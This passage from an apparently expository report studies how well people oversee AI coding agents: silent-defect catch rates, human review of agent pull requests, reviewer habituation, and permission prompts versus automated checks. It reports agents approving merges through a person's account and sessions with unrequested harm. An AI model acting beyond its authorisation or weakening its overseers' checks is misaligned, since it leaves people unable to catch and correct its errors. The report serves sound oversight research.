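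Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect.

| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
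| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first request listed, not their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated upper and lower case as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

In the defect that almost everyone missed, the code compared two times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", a one-character error similar to the reversed comparison in the online shop's clean-up job. To expose it, a participant had to think of testing two classes where one ended exactly as the other began. A test for the refund error was easier to think of, because a charge followed by an equal refund should obviously come to zero.

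Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant, who ran the supplied tests and the required checks, explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." In 40 attempts, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence of the defect. Participants did not recognise what the evidence meant in five of the 35. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.

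These counts fit the division into looking, seeing and acting. Participants looked, in the sense of doing more than the required check, in 65 of 71 attempts. They saw the defect in 32 of those 65, and fixed it in 28 of those 32:

catch rate = 0.92 × 0.49 × 0.88 = 0.39

Most of the loss therefore came from participants who looked but didn't see the error. That split depends on what counts as a look. If a look has to involve either a risk specific to the task or a direct inspection that led to a fix, only 42 attempts qualify. The share of attempts that included a look then falls to 0.59, and the share of those in which participants saw the error rises to 0.76. Under either definition, participants more often failed because they didn't know what to check for, and rarely because they did nothing. A log of their activity would have looked reassuring, as would one for the space capsule students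 who opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Participants' confidence ratings were no help in identifying the defects they failed to resolve. In 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

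Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. So instead of asking reviewers whether they are sure, a team might learn more by asking whether they checked something more carefully than usual. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

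Resolved cases took 10.8 minutes on average and unresolved ones 5.8. Some of the difference must be the time people spent on repairs after they found the defect, but probably not all of it. Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with nothing to repair, where programmers took 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a wrong assertion and 97 when they approved it. Still, spending more time is not enough to find a defect, since participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where one found the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did.

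Skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or Python expertise helped people judge assertions.

Participants also caught more silent defects in the second round, 18 of 35 (51%) compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. Between rounds they saw the results for their first three solutions, so many learned that they had handed over faulty code. They didn't check more often afterwards, but they recognised the defect more often. About 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second went beyond the required checks. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement, as one participant thought there might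 be a "trap in the questions". The first-round figure is probably closer to what happens at work, where people don't expect anyone to have planted errors.

### After a visible failure

The result in this experiment that looks most like a threshold concerns task order. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, and that a single success may undo this.

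The samples are very small, and the 11 attempts came from only six people. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0% to 41% for 1 of 11 and from 29% to 71% for 12 of 24. They are probably too narrow, because they treat each attempt as independent although most people contributed two. The researchers allowed for this by comparing participants instead of attempts, which gave a p-value of 0.046, and the difference remained when they adjusted for task difficulty. But if one more participant in the smaller group had found a defect, Fisher's exact test on the counts would give a p-value of about 0.14. The researchers call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

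Participants whose silent defect came before that round's visible failure resolved about four in ten of these defects. If a warning simply wore off, people who had seen one success since the warning should have returned to about that rate, but they did far worse. A success straight after a failure might be especially reassuring because it suggests that the problem is over, though with six people, chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

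If the effect is real, a reviewer's catch rate can vary widely at a fixed level of delegation. The agent did the same amount of work in every task, and what changed was how recently it had failed. The effect is therefore not a jump caused by delegating more work, but it would make a real threshold harder to find. A study that measured one level of delegation just after a failure and another after a run of successes could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of delegation.

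### Size, polish and error signals

Programmers caught 49% of wrong assertions in one experiment and 39% of silent defects in another. These rates can't be placed on one curve from suggestion to drafting because they come from different studies with different tasks. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers only had to say whether an assertion was right, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to find the fault and repair it, and the radiologists had to choose a rating on a scale. The studies also differed in the share of outputs that were wrong and in the reasons people had to be suspicious. Catch rates ranged from 10% to 82% among the assertions and from 8% to 75% among the silent defects. Both ranges are much wider than the gap between the averages, so a different choice of errors could have reversed which average was higher.

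The studies are more useful for working out why people might do worse with drafts. Size, the most obvious explanation, doesn't seem to be enough on its own. An assertion is about as short as a suggestion, and people still missed half of the wrong ones. The functions in *Looks Fine to Me* were all short, yet the catch rate varied ninefold among them. The programmers judging assertions hadn't written the code themselves, which may matter more than length. Size could still affect whether people look at all, since someone might skip 30% of a long draft but not of a single line. Measuring its effect would require putting the same error into a short piece of work and a long one, which none of these experiments did.

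A draft may also mislead people because it looks finished. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Direct evidence that polish makes people miss errors is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but the studies it identified had not tested this.

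Kaufman and colleagues came close to testing this by adding plain-English explanations to some assertions. Explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were correct. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) and less accurate than with a complete one. So a fluent but incomplete explanation can make people more confident in a judgement without improving it. The effect is modest, and it concerns an added explanation rather than how finished the work itself was.

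The presence of an error signal has the strongest support of the three explanations. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified visible failures but missed most silent ones, in tasks of the same size from the same agent. The contrast is partly due to the design, because participants could not move on until the checks passed, and a comment described the problem. Still, the failed check and its comment spared participants from having to decide that something might be wrong, guess what it was and think of a test for it, as they had to with a silent defect.

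*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do after a failed test shows them that AI-written code is wrong. In an introductory course, 917 students described programs to an AI model, which wrote the code. If the code was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, and students could see that it failed a test. They often repaired these bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the failure came from their own prompt. Because students saw the failed test, the experiment doesn't measure how often people notice errors on their own. It suggests that small errors of this kind are fairly easy to repair once people know about them.

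A signal can accompany work at any delegation level, but it probably arrives sooner for suggestions than for complete drafts. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' study ran their code an average of 15 times during a single task, so they could discover a wrong line within minutes. A person who receives a finished draft has fewer such chances along the way. Passing tests can also mislead people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct because it had passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts.

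An agent that tests its own work before handing it over also changes which errors are left for the reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes 100 errors, of which 60 are visible because they make a test fail and 40 are silent. A reviewer who catches all the visible errors and 39% of the silent ones has a catch rate of about 76%. Now suppose the agent runs the tests first and fixes 50 of the visible errors. The reviewer receives 10 visible errors and 40 silent ones, catches each kind at the same rate as before, and has an overall catch rate of about 51%. The catch rate has fallen by a third, although the reviewer is just as good and about 24 errors get through in both cases. A team that wanted to know whether its reviewers were getting worse would have to count silent and visible errors separately.

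## Does code review weaken when AI agents write the changes?

Software teams leave a large public record of how they check each other's work, and since 2025 many of the changes in that record have come from AI agents. Unlike in laboratory studies, where researchers plant the errors themselves, nobody knows how many errors a real project contains. The record is fairly good evidence of whether somebody responded to a change, but much weaker evidence of whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

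### What happens to a pull request

When the online shop's assistant finishes its clean-up job, it saves the new code on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and opens a pull request with a title, a description and a list of every changed line. The project's automatic checks run. Colleagues or other AI tools can comment on the whole change or on single lines, and a reviewer can submit a verdict of approve, request changes or comment only. The programmer or the assistant answers with further edits, called commits. Somebody then merges the change into the main version or closes the request without merging it. Some projects block merging until someone other than the author has approved, while others let the person who ran the agent merge its work straight away.

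Anyone can see these steps for a public project on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, along with when they happened and which account took them. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests written by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks), it also includes the discussion, verdicts, comments on single lines and commits.

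Most of the studies below use some part of AIDev, so they share its limits. Its data ends when several of the agents it covers were only months old. It is also skewed toward Codex, which wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

### Does anyone look?

Whether people review a change at all seems to matter for quality. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) linked low review coverage to more defects after release in human-written software (cited in Farrag 2026, *Reviewing Beyond the Change*).

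Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61.4% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Only AI agents reviewed another 22.7%, and people visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. Agents also wrote about 72% of the 39,122 review comments, and 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check.

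These figures probably understate human review. The total of 39,122 exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores 28,875 verdicts and 19,450 comments on single lines in separate tables. If Duma and colleagues counted only the discussion comments, they missed reviewers who marked an error on the line where it occurred. They also acknowledge counting silent approvals as no review.

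The share is also low for human-written changes. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's. The form of review differed more, with people reviewing without any AI involvement in 8% of the reviewed agent requests and 25% of the reviewed human ones.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 projects for longer and found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. That was slightly below the share for human-written changes, which held steady at about 14%.

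| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | More than 100 stars | At least ten stars, with changes from both agents and people |
| Period for agents' changes | Up to July 2025 | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Changes counted | All, merged or not | Merged only |
| Agents' changes without visible human review | 84% | Over 50% at first, about 12% at the end |
| People's changes without visible human review | 69%, in projects with both kinds | About 14% throughout |

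The two results conflict less than they seem to. AIDev ends early in the period that Agarwal and colleagues cover, and both found that people reviewed few of the agents' changes at that time. Counting unmerged requests also raises the unreviewed share, since *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging. Merged changes are the better measure of oversight, because a change that nobody reads or merges may waste effort but does no harm.

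The label "human-reviewed" can also mislead. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) describe 9,799 of 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev (89%) as human-reviewed. They meant to remove requests reviewed only by bots, but every merged Codex request stayed in, so the label apparently includes many requests that nobody commented on.

The unreviewed share of agents' changes varied widely by type. In projects that merged some changes without review, people left no review on 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructurings of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the range was 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think projects chose what to review by how risky it looked. That would be sensible, although a bad test can let errors through in every later change that relies on it.

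Projects also varied widely around the average. In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agents' changes unreviewed. But 34% of projects with agent-written changes merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and 13% did so in February 2026. Most of that drop was matched by growth in the share of projects that reviewed every change. The smooth curve for the whole sample may therefore result largely from projects switching from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything, or from new projects that reviewed from the start.

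How independent this review was depends on who counts as the author. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, averaged across projects, the only human who took part was the person who had run the agent. Somebody else took part in another 25.4%. For human-written pull requests, somebody other than the author took part in 48.0%. The rate of independent review has therefore fallen by almost half if the operator counts as the author, but risen to 65.5% if the agent does, because the operator is then an independent reviewer. Operators know what the agent was supposed to do, which helps them check its work, but they may also share a misunderstanding that led to an error.

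The improvement in coverage is evidence against a tipping point in whether people review changes at all. If unreviewed merges had encouraged more unreviewed merges, their share should have stayed high or grown. It fell, presumably while agents were doing more of the work. But the curve does not show a collapse followed by a recovery, because the share was already high when the agents were new and these projects had no earlier habit of carefully reviewing agents' work to lose. The curve also plots the share by date, and nobody measured how much each project delegated, so a project that reviewed small agent changes but stopped reviewing them above some size would not stand out.

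### Reading without a record, and a record without reading

Maintainers can reply that reading code without commenting leaves no record. A developer may read every line, find nothing wrong and merge the change, or may review it in the agent's own interface before the pull request exists. Duma and colleagues make the same point about their data, and Agarwal and colleagues note that review can happen outside GitHub.

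Some evidence suggests that people review changes without leaving a record. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found no observable reason for rejecting 33.1% of them. Somebody may have read and judged some of those changes without writing anything, although others may have been abandoned. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted pull requests less often when the description did not match the code. Those pull requests also had fewer recorded reviews than the rest, 0.42 on average against 0.74, so some people probably noticed the mismatch without recording it.

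Merge speed alone does not show whether review has weakened. In May 2025, the median agent-written change in Agarwal and colleagues' sample was merged after about 20 minutes, compared with about five hours for a human-written one. Twenty minutes is enough time to read a short change. By early 2026, the median for agent-written changes had risen to between two and three hours, but most of that time could have been spent waiting.

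Approval records can also suggest that people read more of the code than they did. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of a London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October 2026, the company's rules required approval from an account other than the author's, and all 263 merges into the main version, excluding those by bots, had it. But 71 of them (27%) had only an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. In some of these cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent, but no record shows which were which.

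The 27% comes from one small company with an unusual number of agents, so it is a poor guide to other teams. Still, it shows that an approval is weaker evidence of human review than it used to be. A count of unreviewed merges can include changes that people read without leaving a record and miss changes that agents approved in people's names, and public data are not enough to determine which error is larger.

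### Do reviewers still catch errors?

A rejected pull request often does not mean that a reviewer caught an error. Of the 9,799 requests that Peralta and colleagues kept in their dataset, projects merged 6,179 and rejected 3,620. In a sample of 353 rejections, only 35.7% involved a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had to do with workflow, for example because a change duplicated another or work on it had stopped. The clear failures also include changes that failed automatic tests, which no person had to spot.

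In a sample of 364 merged changes written by AI agents, 79.1% showed no visible correction. In 7.7%, the agent acted on reviewers' feedback, and in another 7.7%, reviewers added their own commits. These corrections often concerned missing tests or the project's conventions. Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of 49 merged Copilot changes but only one of 167 from Codex. Projects may have used Codex for simpler jobs, or its users may have checked the work before opening the pull request.

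When people do comment, they exchange slightly more messages about AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds, or about one extra round in every five conversations. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny, worse code, or agents that answer every remark. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for people's changes but 2.8% lower odds for agents' changes. A long discussion of an agent's change may often mean it needs a lot of repair.

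Problems that appear after merging are closer to what oversight is meant to prevent. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that repaired something a merged change had introduced. A language model judged the candidates, and a person rechecked a sample of the fixes it identified and confirmed about 90% of them. Within 30 days of merging, 3.68% of agents' changes needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

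More errors therefore seem to get through when agents write the code, but reviewers may still be catching the same share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people's changes contain an error and reviewers catch 75% of these, so 2.5% of changes need a fix later. The rate for agents would be 4% if 16% of their changes contained an error and reviewers still caught 75%. It would also be 4% if review were weaker, with errors in 10% of changes and reviewers catching only 60% of them. The rates for people and agents both leave out errors that nobody noticed within a month.

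The link between review and later fixes is also hard to interpret. Across all projects, agents' changes that later needed a fix had spent somewhat less time under review and received fewer reviews and comments, as one would expect if review works. Within the same project, however, a change with ten times as many reviews and comments as another had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and contain more errors, including some that reviewers miss.

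Manji's records contain a rare public example of an error that a reviewer saw but did not stop. The reviewer approved two agent-written changes on condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals without the condition, and both changes were merged into the main version without the fix. A request for changes would have blocked the merge until the reviewer was satisfied.

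### Good code or careless review?

Many studies report approval and merge rates, probably because they are the easiest things to count. As with suggestions, these rates are poor measures of oversight, because reviewers approve more both when the code is good and when they stop checking it. Agarwal and colleagues note that published studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's. The answer depends on which agents and projects a study includes.

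In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to follow 400 reviewers over time. Each had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and together they accounted for 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each reviewer's history, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose more, from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on single lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

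Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, meaning that reviewers check less after a run of good experiences. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had only learned to trust the agents appropriately, they would have approved more but inspected just as deeply. The changes stayed about the same size. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

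The same correlation would appear if the agents' code improved, because reviewers would find fewer problems to comment on and would approve more of it. All the agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against this explanation, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. They did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that this leaves the question open.

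A hypothetical example shows why that missing measure matters. If half of the changes are sound, and reviewers approve 56% of the sound ones and 4% of the faulty ones, the overall approval rate is 30%. That rate rises to 37% with no decline in review if the share of sound changes grows to 63%. It also rises to 37% if the code stays the same but review gets much worse, with reviewers approving 18% of the faulty changes instead of 4%.

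Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents are now capable enough for software teams to do without traditional human review. If so, sensible reviewers should approve more and comment less. Approval data cannot test this claim, because they would look the same if it were false.

Agarwal and colleagues say the habituation result runs opposite to their own finding that review coverage improved. Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviews a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers do once they are reviewing. A project could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to nearly all of them while each review became more superficial, and its catch rate could then rise or fall.

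If habituation is real, it seems to have been gradual on average. The approval rate rose unevenly across the ten steps from least to most experienced, by at most 5.2 percentage points between neighbouring steps. However, an average over 400 people would hide sudden changes in individuals, and 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

### Does review get shallower as changes get larger?

The number of changed lines varies in small increments, so it should be a good measure for detecting a threshold. Research on human-written code suggests that larger changes are harder to review. Among the older studies Farrag cites, Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that the share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files. Beller and colleagues (2014) found, in one of two projects, that reviewers prompted more corrections to tasks that altered more code and more files. A reviewer can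 therefore do more work on a large change and still check each part less well. As Farrag describes them, neither study identifies a size at which review suddenly fails.

Most of the data on agent-written changes concern whether they were merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that projects merged larger agent changes less often, even after controlling for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also found that larger changes were merged less often, though the effect was small. Failed automatic checks had a larger effect, with each additional failure lowering the odds of merging by about 15%. The 2026 paper summarises the effect of size in a single odds ratio, which assumes a smooth relationship and so could not reveal a kink or a jump.

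A falling merge rate is also weak evidence of how closely people read. A reviewer given a 2,000-line change may read it all and find more faults, close the request unread, or skim it and approve. The first two responses lower the merge rate and keep errors out, while the third lets them in. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more willing to review an AI-written change if, among other things, its scope was limited and somebody took responsibility for it. Without such signs, they were more likely to postpone or reject it. If reviewers act as they say, refusal protects many projects from oversized changes, at least while reviewers are free to refuse.

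One result looks like a sudden step. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* divided agents' requests into three groups by size and found that small and medium ones closed within minutes, while large ones took hours (5.7 hours for those unrelated to security). But it measured size by the length of the description, counting 70 words or more as large, and three groups are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The mix of agents may also differ between the groups. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged Codex's changes faster than Copilot's or Claude's, possibly because people gave Codex simpler tasks. If the step is real, it is probably reassuring, because it suggests that people take longer over larger changes.

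Reviewers might deliberately create a threshold in how deeply they review. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises them to spend the first minute or two classifying a change as narrow or complex, and to base the depth of review on that classification. A reviewer who follows this advice will treat two changes of nearly equal size very differently if they fall on opposite sides of the line. Different reviewers will draw the line in different places, so a curve averaged over many of them could still look smooth.

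Even the recorded size of a change depends partly on how the work is split into pull requests. At Manji's company, agents redesigned the product's screens in eight pull requests, each building on the one before. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review of several hundred characters on each. The records do not show when the engineer started reading or how much of the text came from review agents. After an agent combined the eight requests, the engineer also approved the combined change, which covered 1,325 lines across 56 files. A dataset that counted each request separately would record mostly small changes with prompt, written human reviews, although the team was checking one large piece of work.

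## How well do people oversee an agent that is carrying out actions?

An agent that is carrying out actions keeps going while its user reads, and some of what it does can't be undone, so whether the user catches an error in time depends on when they look as well as how carefully. By contrast, a pull request changes nothing until somebody merges it, so a slow or distracted reviewer mostly delays the team.

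### Before, during and after

Suppose the online shop's programmer asks the assistant to delete the expired discount codes from the live database and then email the customers who held them. The assistant again reverses the comparison, and the programmer has four chances to notice.

| Form of oversight | What the programmer sees | What the programmer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | "Delete the expired codes, then email the customers" | Change anything, but the plan doesn't contain the comparison |
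| Approving each action | The exact deletion command, among dozens of harmless ones | Refuse the command |
| Watching and interrupting | Commands and results scrolling past | Stop the assistant, if the deletion hasn't finished |
| Checking afterwards | The full record and the changed database | Restore a backup, if there is one, but the emails have gone |

The later the programmer looks, the more evidence there is of the error and the less they can do about it.

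Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers combine these methods. They set limits in advance, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the result. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would let through any defect that the tests missed. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) could also read the agent's displayed reasoning, but several skipped it because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. The complaint is fair, because every form of oversight takes some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

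### One dangerous command among the prompts

With a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to approve a single action before taking it. In principle this is the strictest of the four methods, because the agent can't take the action until the user agrees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well permission prompts work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

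Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. People often give each request less thought as requests pile up, which is often called approval fatigue.

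Like the results from Skitka's two groups of students, these two rates can't show whether the decline was gradual or sudden. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't trace any individual's decline either. It's also unclear from Anthropic's article whether the vendor randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

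Testers who approved the command either didn't read it or read it without recognising the danger. Their knowledge of commands presumably didn't get worse during the session, so the rate probably fell from 17% to 5% because they were checking less. The low starting rate is harder to explain, since some testers may never have known what the command would do.

The refusal rate fell by more than two thirds during the experiment, even though delegation stayed constant because every prompt covered a single action. When an agent asks about more of its actions, its user delegates less but reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. People might refuse a larger share of dangerous commands if the agent asked about fewer harmless ones, though the experiment did not test this.

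Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch at work, but permission prompts would look like a dependable safeguard only if the true figure were several times higher.

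The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. All of these commands were dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that each method blocked. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

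The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused 137 of those (15%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed (5%), so these were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve every command would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person behind an automated check may therefore add much less than their own catch rate suggests, for the same reason that reviewers are left with mostly silent defects after an agent runs its own tests.

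### Are people better at checking plans?

In everyday use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through them by reflex.

As with code suggestions, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve commands carelessly. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a user who refused exactly those commands would approve 99.5% of prompts, more than the 97% people approve now. The result of the planted command is much better evidence of careless approval than that rate.

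Similarly, the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors when they review plans. Most permission prompts concern routine commands that nobody has a reason to refuse, whereas a user may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different approach. Still, people probably do think harder about plans, which are rarer and written in ordinary language.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured this more directly by giving 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a repair, and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted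 the plan to produce the right result.

In three of the tasks, the assistant's original plan was flawed, and participants' trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. In the three tasks with good plans, it matched in 75% to 97% of cases. The difference arose because participants trusted nearly all the plans, not because they were much better at recognising good ones. The correlation between a plan's quality and whether participants trusted it was only 0.06.

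Letting participants edit the plans didn't help overall. It improved one of the flawed plans but made another worse, along with all three good ones. The good plans started with the top score of 5 and fell to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. When participants could edit the plan but not the actions, the share of alarm tasks that ended correctly fell from 95% to 75%. A catch rate wouldn't show this kind of harm because it doesn't include errors that people introduce.

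The timing of a check can matter more than its thoroughness, as it did in the currency task. The plan put two trades into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left out a trade. Nobody could repair this error during execution, so participants who could correct every action but not the plan never got the right result. Those who could edit the plan got the right result in only 10% to 13% of cases.

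Approving individual actions clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% without step-by-step involvement and 22% or 23% with it. Neither kind of approval replaced the other, because people could catch mistakes in the plan when approving it and mistakes in carrying it out when approving actions, but they missed most of both kinds.

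### Turning the prompts off

Many users stop answering prompts altogether by turning on an auto-approve setting, which lets an agent act without asking. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with this setting on, and 62% of users had at some point either used it or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Users with such a rule still see other prompts, so the controls can look tighter than they are.

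Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic describes the increase as gradual and thinks it reflects steadily growing trust.

Full auto-approve, however, is either on or off. Suppose that 20 of 100 users have it on from the start and another 20 turn it on at different times, one every 35 to 40 sessions. The average auto-approval rate rises one percentage point at a time, so a chart of it shows a gentle slope. But each of those 20 later users goes from manually approving every action to manually approving none between one session and the next, and the other 80 don't change.

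The same averages could also come from people who use auto-approve a little more often each month, perhaps for tasks they consider safe. Anthropic's chart can't separate these possibilities, partly because it shows a smoothed line, which would round off any corner or break. (A later section returns to what happens when researchers pool people with different breaking points.)

Some of the rise may have happened without anyone changing their behaviour. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, in which case the average would rise at higher session counts because fewer light users reached them.

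Turning the prompts off may also reduce oversight less than it appears to. The share of actions that need the user's approval falls from 100% to zero. But if the user was as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the share of dangerous commands they stop falls from about 14% to zero, or from about 5% if they had already answered dozens of prompts. In that case, most of the loss of oversight happened while the prompts were still on. The drop is much larger for the minority of users who read each command.

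Users turn on automatic approval at different times, but a company can turn it on for many of them at once. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The share of actions that people approved by hand probably fell steeply within weeks, whatever the earlier trend. In auto mode, an automated check replaces manual approval, but manual approval resumes after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. People may pay more attention to prompts that are rare and follow a warning than to routine ones, although Anthropic's experiment did not test that.

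Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the changes affect important production systems. This makes sense if people review much better when the stakes are high. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did, but no one tested this by planting a dangerous command in their most important work.

### Do experienced users monitor instead?

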